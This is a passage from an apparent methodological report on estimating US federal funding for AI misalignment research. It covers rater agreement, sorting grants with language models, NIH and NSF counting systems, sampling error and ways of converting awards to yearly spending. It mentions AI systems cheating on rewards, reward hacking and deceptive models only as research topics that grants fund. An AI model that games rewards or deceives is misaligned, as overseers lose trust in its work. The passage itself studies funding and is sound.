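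A discount for usefulness also changes what the total measures. If a $200,000 award for research on adversarial images gets a weight of 0.1, it adds $20,000 to the total. That figure is the estimator's guess at how much misalignment research would be equally useful, not money spent on misalignment. A weight for content is easier to defend because readers can check it against the grant's text. Perlis (2025), in *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, gave mental health grants 0 if they did not address a subject, 0.5 if the applicant mentioned it without focusing on it, and 1 if it was a focus. An estimator who wants to include adjacent work can report its undiscounted total next to the core figure, so that readers can apply their own discount.

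### Measuring agreement between readers

When two people sort the same awards separately, the share on which they agree is a poor measure of success, because readers who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of awards on which the readers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each said yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

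Suppose two readers sort 100 awards:

| | Reader B counts it | Reader B rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A counts it | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Reader A rejects it | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 15 + 70 = 85 awards, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. Reader A says yes 20% of the time and Reader B 25%, so by chance both would say yes to 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of awards and both would say no to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.65, and κ is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which measured how well people and a language model agreed about research abstracts, treats values below 0.6 as a sign of a lack of strong agreement.

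Raw agreement is even more misleading when the subject is rare. If two readers go through 1,000 AI awards and each accepts 20, but only 10 of those are the same, they agree on 980 awards, or 98%, while kappa is only 0.49. If every award is worth $200,000, both readers will also report a total of $4 million, so comparing their totals would not reveal the disagreement.

People find alignment papers hard to label. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), three annotators read titles and abstracts and marked whether each paper was about alignment. On the first 100 papers, one pair of annotators reached a kappa of 0.79, but the other two pairs reached only 0.45 and 0.42. In a second round, the average kappa rose by 0.25. Practicing on a shared batch therefore seems worthwhile, and an estimate from a single reader who hasn't done so deserves some suspicion.

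Misalignment research is particularly hard to tell apart from robustness research. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had one person and two language models label 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology. The models' kappas with the human were 0.75 and 0.71 for robustness, but 0.53 and 0.51 for machine ethics and safety, the lowest of the six subjects. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the subjects. They give the example of a paper on how a model's safety degrades under attack, which concerns both robustness and safety.

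Readers can reach a high kappa with a bad rule. For example, two readers who both count every mention of safety will agree almost perfectly and produce the same inflated total.

### What titles and abstracts leave out

Outside readers of federal awards usually see only the title and abstract, but insiders can see more. In *Studying de-implementation in health*, two researchers with access to NIH's internal files downloaded the complete grant applications and read each one twice before finalizing its codes.

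In the full application, applicants explain how the work divides into parts and what each part involves. Suppose a robotics award has four equal parts, and one tests whether the robot cheats on its reward. The abstract may give that part a single sentence or omit it. Judging the award by its stated aim might then set w to 0, even though a quarter of the work is relevant. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that its sorting could miss such aims.

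An estimator can also make the opposite error and count a grant as misalignment research when it isn't. Applicants write abstracts partly to win funding, and they can easily add a sentence about making advanced AI safe that may have little to do with their experiments. One check is to look at what the team went on to publish. *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* compared the language of 400 grant abstracts, including NSF awards for AI, with that of papers that came out of the grants. An estimator could do the same for the 20 or 30 largest awards in the total, though recent awards may not have produced papers yet.

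### Sorting by language model

A language model can read every abstract in a database. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using one in place of human readers works fairly well when the subject is well defined.

The closest parallel to an estimate of misalignment spending comes from medicine. NIH publishes no total for research on venous thromboembolism, the formation of dangerous blood clots in veins, but Coute, Toy and colleagues (2026) calculated one in *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*. They searched ten years of grants for eight clot-related terms and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, assess each of the 2,130 resulting abstracts separately. The instructions listed ten grounds for accepting a grant and six for rejecting it. For example, the model had to reject research on clots in arteries, and to reject general work on inflammation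 unless it explicitly focused on clots in veins. It had to write out its reasoning before giving a label. The model accepted 1,114 grants, worth $506.4 million.

Two people also sorted the 163 grants from 2015, and their kappa with each other was 0.95. Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more raters, was 0.71 for the two people and the model together. Since Fleiss' kappa is usually close to the average of the kappas for each pair, the model's kappa with each person was probably nearer 0.6. That level of agreement is usable, but clearly worse than a second human reader's.

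Perlis used GPT-4 Turbo to score 8,897 mental health grants and rated 150 randomly chosen title-and-abstract pairs per subject without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the two sets of ratings (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 across subjects.

Newer models may do better, but they won't make a vague category clear. Gupta and colleagues used two models, including Claude Sonnet 5, which is much newer than the models in the medical studies. Its kappa with the human was 0.89 on fairness and bias, but 0.53 on ethics and safety. The same model read the same papers, so the difference probably comes from the categories.

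The instructions given to the model therefore matter at least as much as the choice of model. Silva and Oduro, who used language models to sort 69,290 papers, call the definitions their main design decision. They classed 2,182 papers as safety research, and interpreting a highly capable system was enough for a paper to qualify. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to sort papers into eight clusters. It put deception and reward hacking under alignment but gave interpretability a separate cluster. An estimate would include the reverse-engineering project if it used Silva and Oduro's safety class, but not if it used this alignment cluster.

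Asking a language model whether an award relates at all to AI safety would be a mistake similar to one the federal government made in 2025. That year the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) include a spreadsheet of 1,162 grant descriptions that a DOGE employee had entered into the chatbot. The prompt was "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", with instructions to answer in under 120 characters. It didn't define DEI, and the words "at all" made even a faint connection grounds for a yes. Fortune (2026) reported that the grants DOGE cancelled included $350,000 for a heating and cooling system.

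False positives are also a bigger problem for misalignment than they were in the blood clot study, where about half of the grants were relevant and false positives and false negatives could roughly cancel out. If only 30 of 3,000 awards are relevant, a model that finds all 30 but wrongly accepts 2% of the rest will return about 59 false positives, and the estimated total will be roughly three times too high. A person should read everything the model accepts, plus a sample of what it rejects.

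The person checking a model's labels should also be wary of persuasive explanations. Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues (2026), in *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts*, asked people and ChatGPT to describe what was new in each of a set of opioid research grants. Human raters who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's descriptions 4.47 out of 5 for detail and the human ones 3.33. Longer descriptions also tended to score somewhat better. The study tested descriptions rather than yes-or-no sorting, but the person checking labels sees the same kind of fluent paragraph next to each one.

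### NIH's spending categories

NIH has an official system for counting research by subject. Its *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) gives yearly totals for 332 categories, from fiscal 2008 to 2025. Congress required the system because NIH's 27 institutes and centres had been sorting their projects by their own definitions.

Each NIH category has a list of terms instead of a written definition. NIH's experts choose the terms and weight them between 0 and 1, and software looks for them in each project's text. Kenschaft and Zuckerman (2010) described how the software worked at the time in *Alternatives for Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization System*. It gave a term in the project's title a weight of 1. For any other term, it divided the term's count by the count of the most frequent term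 and took the square root. It placed the project in a category if the project's weights were close enough to the category's.

If this weighting were applied to AI, an abstract that used "robustness" four times and "misalignment" once would get a misalignment weight of √(1/4) = 0.5. If the applicant cut three uses of "robustness", the weight would rise to 1, although the project would be the same.

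The system has the advantage of applying one definition across all of NIH. NIH also publishes the list of projects behind each total, so outsiders can see what it counted. The totals include contracts and research in NIH's own laboratories, which a search of grants would miss.

Repeatable results can still be wrong. Kenschaft and Zuckerman quote an evaluation of test data from fiscal 2005 and 2006 that found good agreement with experts for "only a small fraction of the roughly 200 categories". The largest categories did worst. NIH made changes afterwards, but nobody had formally evaluated them by 2010. Kenschaft and Zuckerman attribute part of the problem to experts at different institutes using conflicting definitions of the categories. NIH warns that the results depend entirely on how clear and specific the project text is.

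NIH also counts every project at its full cost in every category where it appears. It gives the example of a hypothetical study of depression in older men with diabetes, which would count in full under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. In the formula, w would therefore always be 0 or 1. Under this method, a project half about robustness and half about misalignment would add its whole budget to both totals, so adding the totals together would count the money twice.

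A few categories don't depend on the text at all. "Drug Abuse" consists of all spending by the National Institute on Drug Abuse and none by any other institute. The equivalent for misalignment would be to count all of CAISI's budget and none of NSF's.

NIH considers new categories once a year, in response to requests from Congress and the public. Blood clots in veins, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates kill about 100,000 Americans a year, still had no category when Coute and colleagues did their count.

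## What a hand-sorted sample of NSF awards found

*Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists' study of NSF awards from fiscal 2018 to 2022, is probably the closest thing to a hand count of federal misalignment research. The Federation, a science policy organisation in Washington, read 500 awards to find out how much of NSF's AI money went to trustworthy AI, because NSF had not published an overview. The study had no category for misalignment, so it doesn't directly provide a figure for that research. It does provide the size of neighbouring subjects, and enough detail to work out how well a sample of 500 awards can measure a rare subject.

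### Drawing and sorting the sample

The Federation looked only at CISE, which funds more AI research than any other part of NSF. It searched NSF's award database for nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning", and the abbreviations AI, ML, NLP and RL. It searched each fiscal year separately and included active and expired awards.

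Each search returned roughly 1,000 awards, or about 5,000 in all. Many had little to do with AI, because the Federation chose recall over precision and relied on reading to remove the irrelevant awards later. The nine terms would still miss an abstract that mentions only "neural networks" or "autonomous systems", though most AI abstracts probably contain at least one of the nine.

The Federation then gave every award a random number and kept the 100 lowest numbers from each year. It read the title and abstract of all 500 and assigned each award a primary aim, adding a second or third aim where a project seemed to have several. It used these seven classes:

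| Class | What the Federation put in it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Making AI systems more competent, and shared resources such as university computing clusters |
| Applications | Using existing AI techniques in another field, such as climatology |
| Interpretability | Explaining how models reach decisions, or building models that are easier to explain |
| Robustness/safety | Making systems reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and identifying possible risks and failures |
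| Fairness | Reducing harmful bias in models |
| Privacy | Training and using models without exposing private data |
| Other | Awards that were not about AI |

When counting fairness research, the Federation included only work on the models themselves and ignored sentences about recruiting researchers from underrepresented groups. This avoided the mistake that caused most of the false positives in the Senate committee's database.

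The robustness/safety class is the most important for this estimate and also the vaguest. The Federation described it mainly in terms of robustness, but also included projects that identify potential risks and failure modes, which could include misalignment. A grant for recognising road signs in fog and a grant for detecting deceptive models could therefore both be classed as "robustness/safety", and the results would not distinguish them.

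### The results

Robustness/safety received about 6% of CISE's AI funding over the five years, and interpretability and fairness received about 2% each. Privacy grew from under 1% in fiscal 2018 to over 6% in fiscal 2022, mostly from around 2020 onward, and the Federation could not identify the cause of the increase. Together, the four classes usually received 10% to 15% of the funding each year, with no clear trend. When the Federation also counted secondary and tertiary aims, about 18% of the money went to projects that focused at least partly on one of the four.

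The study's summary gives slightly different numbers for privacy, a rise from 0.1% to about 5%. A single award out of 100 would be 1% of the awards, so the 0.1% only makes sense as a share of the money, perhaps from one very small grant. This suggests that the Federation calculated its shares by money rather than by number of awards.

The difference between 18% and the 10–15% range comes from projects with more than one aim, like James Foulds's at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Foulds won nearly $550,000 over five years to improve both the fairness and the robustness of AI algorithms (UMBC, 2021). Counting only primary aims would credit the whole award to one of those subjects.

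The Federation also added up NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI. They came to around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the nearly $800 million NSF spends on AI, much less than the 10–15% from the sample. The gap is only partly due to the sample covering just CISE rather than all of NSF. Even if CISE paid for every dedicated programme, $20 million would be about 6% of its AI budget. So more than half of the trustworthy AI money in the sample probably came through general programmes, where researchers can propose work on almost any part of computer science. Counting only programmes with "trustworthy" or "safe" in the name would miss this money.

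### Converting the shares to dollars

The Federation measured shares of CISE's funding, but the $800 million is for all of NSF. Multiplying the shares by $800 million therefore gives estimates that are too high, at $16 million a year for interpretability (2%) and $48 million a year for robustness/safety (6%).

NSF recorded $701.78 million of AI funding in fiscal 2021, the fourth of the five years in the sample. CISE accounted for $344 million of that, or 49%. The table applies the shares to both amounts.

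| Research aim | Share | Of $800 million (all NSF) | Of $344 million (CISE, 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2% | $16 million | $6.9 million |
| Fairness | 2% | $16 million | $6.9 million |
| Robustness/safety | 6% | $48 million | $20.6 million |
| All four classes, primary aim | 10–15% | $80–120 million | $34–52 million |
| All four classes, any aim | 18% | $144 million | $62 million |

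The last column understates NSF's total because other directorates also fund some trustworthy AI research, though probably proportionally less. In fiscal 2021 the directorate for mathematics and physical sciences spent $110.63 million on AI and engineering spent $85.86 million, but much of that probably went to using AI in other sciences or building machines. If the other directorates funded interpretability at a rate between zero and CISE's 2%, NSF spent between $6.9 million and $14 million on it that year.

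The $800 million figure is also a poor match for the sample period. It is about $100 million more than NSF spent on AI in fiscal 2021 and is closer to the total for fiscal 2023, after the sample ended. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* put that year's AI funding at over $800 million.

### Sampling error

These conversions treat 2% and 6% as exact, but they come from a small number of awards. The study's text doesn't give the number of AI awards among the 500. If there were 300, or 60 a year, and all were the same size, 2% would correspond to six awards. A different random sample could easily have contained three or ten.

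A 95% confidence interval shows how much difference this makes. If someone drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For small shares, Wilson's formula works well:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of AI awards in it, and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95%. With p = 0.02 and n = 300, the formula gives (0.0264 ± 0.0171) / 1.0128, or about 0.9% to 4.3%. Applied to $800 million, that range is $7 million to $34 million a year. For robustness/safety, 18 awards out of 300 give a range of 3.8% to 9.3%.

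Misalignment may not have appeared in the sample at all. If none of the 300 awards concerned it, the best single guess is zero, but that doesn't mean NSF funded none. The upper limit is the share at which a sample of 300 would have only a 5% chance of containing no such award:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Solving for p gives almost exactly 1%, which is $8 million a year on the $800 million base or $3.4 million on CISE's base. Dividing 3 by the number of awards in the sample is a quick way to get the same answer.

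Suppose, for example, that CISE made 3,000 AI awards over the five years, and 15 of them (0.5%) were about misalignment. Each award had a one-in-ten chance of being sampled, so the chance that the sample missed all 15 is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%.

The assumption of 300 AI awards affects these ranges, but not dramatically:

| AI awards in the sample | 95% interval when the sample share is 2% | Upper limit when the sample has none |
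|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8% to 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 0.9% to 4.3% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 0.7% |

The real number may have been below 300. GovCIO Media reported that NSF funded about 500 new AI projects across the whole agency in fiscal 2023. The Federation's search found about 1,000 awards a year in CISE alone, so if earlier years were similar, fewer than half of those were AI projects. However, NSF's officials may have used a stricter definition of an AI project.

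The Federation did not expect the proportions to change massively if it read 20% or 30% of the awards instead of 10%. That expectation is reasonable for the four classes combined. For a class at 2%, though, tripling the sample would usefully narrow the range to about 1.3% to 3.1%. An estimate for a subject at 0.2% would still depend on one or two awards.

Year-by-year comparisons are even less reliable. With 60 AI awards a year, the growth in privacy research from under 1% to over 6% might be a change from one award to four. If the true share had stayed constant and the two years had five such awards in total, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 36% of the time. The increase may well be real, because the share was higher for several years in a row starting around 2020, which is better evidence than comparing only the first and last years. The lack of a trend in the combined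 share is also weak evidence that nothing changed. Chance would typically move that share by about four percentage points from one year to the next, enough to hide a rise from 10% to 15%.

### A few very large awards

The intervals above assume that every award is the same size, but NSF's awards vary a lot. Each of its National AI Research Institutes was due to receive up to $20 million over five years, about 36 times as much as Foulds's award. NSF paid for 14 institutes in fiscal 2020 and 2021, and trustworthy AI was one of the themes. Ordinary research grants vary much less, but some large ones still pull the average up. NSF estimated the fiscal 2025 median at $154,200 a year, about a fifth less than the average.

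A standard approximation converts uneven awards into an equivalent number of equal ones:

effective n = (Σa)² / Σ(a²)

where a is the size of each award. Take 299 awards of $500,000 and a single institute at $20 million. The institute has nearly 12% of the money, and the effective sample size falls from 300 to about 60. The range around a 2% share then widens to roughly 0.4% to 9%.

The effect on a single year would be even larger. In a year's sample of 59 awards of $500,000 and one $20 million institute, the institute would have 40% of the money. The combined share for trustworthy AI usually stayed between 10% and 15%, so the institute devoted to trustworthy AI was almost certainly not in the sample. Its absence is unsurprising, since any given award had a one-in-ten chance of selection, but it means that the shares probably leave out the largest trustworthy AI award of the period.

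Counting the largest awards separately removes most of the extra error. An estimator can read every award above, say, $2 million, take a random sample of the rest, and add the two results. Reading the large awards takes little time because there are few of them.

None of these calculations accounts for sorting mistakes. The Federation warned that its method "heavily relies upon individual judgments", and it did not report how often two readers agreed. Three false positives would raise a class of six awards from 2% to 3%.

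### What this means for misalignment

The 6% share for robustness/safety is the figure most likely to be misquoted as federal spending on misalignment research, but that class is largely work on how AI systems handle unfamiliar or hostile inputs. If a tenth of the class's funding went to misalignment research, CISE spent about $2 million on it in fiscal 2021; if a third did, it spent about $7 million. The published shares give no basis for choosing between these estimates.

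The share could also be higher than 6%, because it depends on which aims are on the sorter's list. A project on reverse-engineering language models would go under interpretability rather than count toward the 6%. A project on inferring what people want from their choices might go under capabilities, since it would make a robot better at its job, and then it would be missing even from the 18%.

The study gives a rough sense of scale. Research on all four trustworthy AI subjects was a modest part of CISE's AI funding, and misalignment research, even counted generously, was very likely smaller than the four combined. If CISE had spent $100 million a year on misalignment research, that would have been more than a quarter of its AI budget, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Annual spending of either $1 million or $10 million would be consistent with them.

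Anyone who wants a better figure for those years can start with the Federation's published list of the sampled awards, which shows how it sorted each one. Sorting the AI awards again, with a separate class for misalignment, would take a day or two. Reading all 5,000 search results would remove the sampling error and take about 50 hours at the speed of the blogger who read 100 abstracts in an hour.

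### Awards since 2022

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on awards made after fiscal 2022, and its shares are a weak guide to later years. The sample ended in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also contains no awards from SLES, which began in 2023 and is one of the dedicated programmes the Federation included in its $20 million figure.

The dollar conversion would also need updating. According to NSF's breakdown by directorate, CISE's part of the agency's AI funding was 49% in fiscal 2021, 54% in the fiscal 2024 plan and 43% in the fiscal 2026 request, so applying CISE's shares to the whole agency would produce a different error each year.

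Several later awards use alignment terms. *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, an NSF award to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, supports research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. This method relies on strong assumptions about what people mean when they prefer one output to another. If those assumptions are wrong, the model can learn something its developers did not intend. The award belongs in any count of misalignment research, but it does not clearly fit any of the Federation's seven classes.

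Paul Goelz's project at Cornell is harder to sort. His NSF award, *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment*, worth an estimated $598,252, supports research on what goes wrong when a training method has access only to noisy comparisons, not people's true preferences. Goelz also plans to use voting theory to design methods that represent different groups proportionally. A reader could classify the project as misalignment research, because the resulting system's goals may differ from its users' goals, or as fairness research, because it is largely about whose preferences count.

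A third award, for $500,000 to Carnegie Mellon University, is titled *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control* and supports research on vehicles and other machines that operate around people. Much of the abstract is about measuring risk when a machine has incomplete information or meets conditions unlike its training data, which is robustness research. Another part is about inferring which risks people perceive and reducing them. A keyword search would count the whole award because of its title, but a careful reader might count half of it or none.

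The reverse problem arises with a project by computer scientist Serena Booth. Brown University's *Serena Booth Receives an NSF CAREER Award for Inferring AI Specifications* (2026) describes plans for AI systems that interpret imperfect instructions by reasoning about the intent behind them. In her own summary, Booth writes of "learning AI specifications from imperfect human input". She doesn't use the word "misalignment", but a system that follows a flawed instruction to the letter is a standard example of misalignment. The project could fit under either capabilities or robustness/safety in the Federation's scheme.

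These four awards show that a repeat of the study would need a separate class for misalignment, with a written rule for cases like Goelz's. It would also need to ignore standard phrases, which could become more common if NSF adopts the Federation's suggestion to ask every AI applicant to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI. The four awards can't show whether misalignment's share has grown, because they were chosen for being interesting.

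## Turning award records into dollars per year

In the formula, a is an award's dollar amount for one fiscal year, but a grant record usually gives a total for the whole project. An estimator can convert that total into a yearly amount in at least four ways, and the results for the same award in the same year can differ by a factor of 20.

### One award, four answers

Suppose NSF signs a four-year, $800,000 award that starts on 1 April 2025, halfway through fiscal 2025. The university spends slowly at first because hiring students takes time. Here is what the award adds to each fiscal year, in thousands of dollars:

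| Method | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value in the first year | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annualised value | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Obligations, standard grant | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obligations, continuing grant | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Outlays | 40 | 170 | 200 | 220 | 170 |

Every row adds up to $800,000. In the annualised row, the first and last years get half as much because the project runs for only half of each. NSF also uses annualised values for the average grant size in its budget documents.

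The choice of method matters mainly when funding changes. If an agency makes ten of these awards at the start of every fiscal year, each year's new awards have a face value of $8 million. The annualised value is also $8 million, because 40 awards are active at any time and each counts for $200,000. If the agency then cuts back to five new awards a year, face value drops to $4 million at once, while annualised value falls by $1 million a year and reaches $4 million in the fourth year.

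A common mistake is to annualise only the new awards. In the steady case that gives $2 million, a quarter of the right answer, because it leaves out the 30 older awards still running. An estimate for fiscal 2026 therefore requires searching back at least four or five years.

Annualised value is probably the best default for misalignment research. There are so few relevant awards that one large grant can make face value jump in a single year, even though the researchers will spend the money over several years. But annualised value falls only gradually when new grants collapse, so an estimate should also include the face value of new awards.

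Outlays respond even more slowly to a change in policy. NSF's main research account had $6.58 billion in new two-year money in fiscal 2025, but NSF paid out only $0.78 billion of it that year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances*. About 90% of the account's $7.74 billion in total outlays came from other money, mostly appropriations from earlier years.

### Standard and continuing grants

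NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide* defines two types of grant. Under a standard grant, NSF agrees to a set level of support for the whole project and does not promise more. Under a continuing grant, it agrees to support an initial period, usually a year, and says it intends to continue support if funds are available and the results justify it. If the invented award is a continuing grant, then at the start $600,000 of its face value is money NSF intends to provide but has not committed.

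According to *Chapter VI* of NSF's guide, the agency rarely cuts later instalments unless it faces major unexpected budget constraints. NSF's public award records list both the intended total and the amount obligated so far, and an estimator should not mix the two.

Agencies can also obligate money early through forward funding, which commits several years of an award's money at once. If NSF did this with the hypothetical continuing grant in fiscal 2026, obligations would rise from $200,000 to $600,000 that year and fall to zero in the next two, although the research would continue as before.

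Something like this happened across the agency in fiscal 2025. According to Briefly's summary of an analysis by the journal *Science*, NSF cut the number of new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100 and forward-funded a number of existing ones. In *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*, Ross (2026), who works with the federal grant tracker Grant Witness, found that NSF had ostensibly spent its full $8.2 billion appropriation that year, but that the budgets of its new awards came to only about $6 billion, down more than 25% from the year before. Total obligations alone would not show that drop.

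Extensions cause a smaller problem. A university can extend most NSF grants once, by up to 12 months, without extra money. Extending the hypothetical award to five years lowers its annualised value to $160,000, even for years that have already passed. Two people who download the same award a year apart can therefore get different totals for fiscal 2026.

### Counting the same money twice

Suppose three universities share the $800,000 project through separate awards of $400,000, $250,000 and $150,000. If an estimator takes the full $800,000 from the lead university's press release and adds the partners' awards, the total will be $1.2 million.

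The lead university might instead receive the whole $800,000 and pass half of it to its partners as subawards. USAspending lists subawards separately, so adding them to the main award also gives $1.2 million. The estimator should normally ignore subawards. But if a small alignment team is working under a large award on another subject, it makes sense to count the subaward and leave out the main award.

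An award can also get a second record when the researcher moves to another university. Ross's count of new awards includes some of these transfers. If the old record still shows the original total, adding the two records together counts the transferred money twice.

Agencies also pay each other. In fiscal 2025, NSF received and obligated $96.63 million from other agencies, including $39.14 million from defence agencies, for purposes such as joint programmes and research facilities. Crediting each award to the agency that made it avoids double counting. An estimator who adds up programme budgets instead has to check whether two agencies' budgets include the same money.

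Even a specialist group, Grant Witness, made a timing error when it combined USAspending with Research.gov, an NSF site that is more up to date but gives obligations only by fiscal year. The group had assumed that each year's money arrived when NSF last updated the award. *Usdates to NSF Funding Curves* (Ross 2026) explains that this produced a false spike in April 2026, because the National Center for Atmospheric Research had received some of its money the previous December. The error moved money between months, so it would not have affected an annual total, but the correction also had to avoid counting twice the obligations that appear in both databases.

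### Ceilings, overhead and private money

An estimate of spending should use the amount obligated under a contract rather than the contract's ceiling. USAspending shows both. The ceiling is the most the government could pay, including for optional work that the agency may never order. For example, a five-year defence contract might have a ceiling of $20 million and $1.5 million obligated so far. Dividing the ceiling by five would give $4 million a year, which is more than the agency has committed in total.

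Overhead, which federal documents call indirect costs, pays for things like buildings, administration and electricity. Universities usually charge it as a percentage of a project's direct costs. If the rate is 60% and applies to all direct costs, the $800,000 award consists of $500,000 for the research team and $300,000 in overhead. The total should include the overhead because the government spends that money too.

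Overhead matters more when comparing federal and private funding, because many foundations pay lower rates. At 15%, the same $500,000 of direct costs would need a grant of $575,000, so the federal award would look 39% larger while paying for the same team. According to the American Institute of Physics, the fiscal 2026 spending law prevents NSF, NASA, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department from changing their overhead rates, so a sudden rate change shouldn't distort comparisons with that year.

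Co-funding is harder to find in the records. When a foundation puts money into an NSF programme, the award record often lists NSF as the funder of the full amount. For example, NSF announced the first SLES awards as a $10.9 million NSF investment, although it ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two philanthropic organisations. Agency totals can also include private money. NSF counts donations in its total budgetary resources, and its separate trust fund for donations paid out $16.0 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Treasury's accounts.

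In the formula, s removes the private part. If a foundation supplies a quarter of a programme's money and nothing shows which awards it paid for, the estimator can set s to 0.75 for every award. The invented award then adds $150,000 a year instead of $200,000, before weighting for relevance. If the foundation's contribution is unpublished, reporting a range is better than assuming s is 1. The foundation's own grant list may include the same money, so adding federal and private totals without this correction could count it twice.

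### Terminated awards

Since 2025, an award's listed total has been a much less reliable guide to how much money the researchers will receive. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reports that more than 3,800 NSF and NIH grants were terminated or frozen that year, with about $3 billion unspent. Courts ordered the agencies to reinstate many of them. About 2,600 were still frozen or cancelled, according to a January 2026 analysis by Nature cited in Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?*

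Kelley and DiMolfetta's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* reported that NSF had cancelled about 430 grants worth around $328 million, including some for deepfake detection and advances in AI. None of these totals gives a separate figure for AI safety or interpretability. To get one, an estimator can take the award numbers already judged relevant and look them up in Grant Witness's table of disrupted NSF grants.

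Grant Witness lists how much NSF had paid on each grant and how much remained. Scott (2026) explains in *NSF grant data update* that the group now freezes both amounts at the first disruption, so the original loss stays visible even if a court later restores the grant. By that method, NSF grants that were still terminated in June 2026 had $762.46 million remaining. The frozen figures measure losses well but understate spending on restored grants, for which the estimator needs USAspending data on later payments.

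If NSF terminated the hypothetical award at the end of fiscal 2026, the university would have received $210,000. An unadjusted spreadsheet would still add $200,000 to each of fiscal 2027 and 2028. The simplest correction is to stop annualising the award at the termination date and start again if the grant resumes.

Public grant records leave out suspensions, even those with no end date, because they are not final actions, according to Ross (2026) in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*. In April 2026, for example, NSF suspended 18 grants to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It had terminated two of them in 2025, but a court had restored them. As of May 2026, NSF had not updated its own list of terminated grants since June 2025, so checking only that list would also miss later terminations.

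### Money that NSF did not commit

An appropriation can also fail to become awards in the year Congress provides it. NSF obligated $6.4 billion in research funds in fiscal 2026, down 23% from $8.3 billion the year before, according to AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026). The number of awards fell faster:

| Fiscal year | Awards |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,937 |
| 2025 | 8,647 |
| 2026 | 6,218 |

The $6.4 billion in obligations includes instalments on older grants and the cost of running research facilities, so dividing it by the 6,218 new awards, which gives about $1 million, does not yield the average value of a new award.

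NSF ended the year with more than $1 billion unobligated, though the exact amount is uncertain. AIP cites a New York Times figure of $1.4 billion and an August estimate of $1.7 billion from the White House budget office. Even $1 billion would be more than ten times the $96.85 million in regular appropriations that NSF carried from fiscal 2025 into fiscal 2026.

The money isn't necessarily lost, because NSF has a second year to commit it. NIH mostly receives one-year money, according to Dworkin in *US science agencies have money; can they spend it?* Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reported that NSF would not have to return unspent money to the Treasury that year. But the money may go to different research. An NSF spokesperson said the agency had carried it over for priorities in line with the administration's, and Nature reported that about $1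 billion was for a White House initiative called Grand Research Challenges.

The 23% drop can't simply be applied to misalignment research, because the agency-wide totals don't show whether NSF cut every field equally. If it did, an expected $10 million from NSF's fiscal 2026 budget would become $7.7 million. Carried-over money can also be counted twice, once in an estimate based on the fiscal 2026 appropriation and again in one based on fiscal 2027 obligations.

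The White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, but Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Adding the pledge to those agencies' budgets would count the same money twice.

A search in early July would miss roughly half of the fiscal year's new NSF grants. From fiscal 2021 to 2024, NSF made an average of 5,865 grants by early July, out of about 11,380 for the full year, according to the Association of American Universities.

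### What an estimate should state

For another person to reproduce the total, the estimate should state:

- the fiscal year, the databases and the date of each download;
- whether a is face value, annualised value, obligations or outlays, and whether the total covers all active awards or only new ones;
- how it divides partial years and treats extensions;
- whether contract figures are ceilings or obligations;
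- how it handles subawards, transfers and money from other agencies;
- whether it includes overhead;
- the value of s for each co-funded programme, and where that value comes from;
- how it treats terminated, suspended and restored awards, and the date of the last check;
- whether carried-over money belongs to the year Congress provided it or the year the agency committed it.

The estimator should also publish a spreadsheet with one row per award and columns for the award number, a, w and s. Someone who prefers obligations to annualised values can then replace one column and recalculate the total without repeating the search or rereading the abstracts.

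## Adding up named programmes at NSF, NIST and the defence agencies

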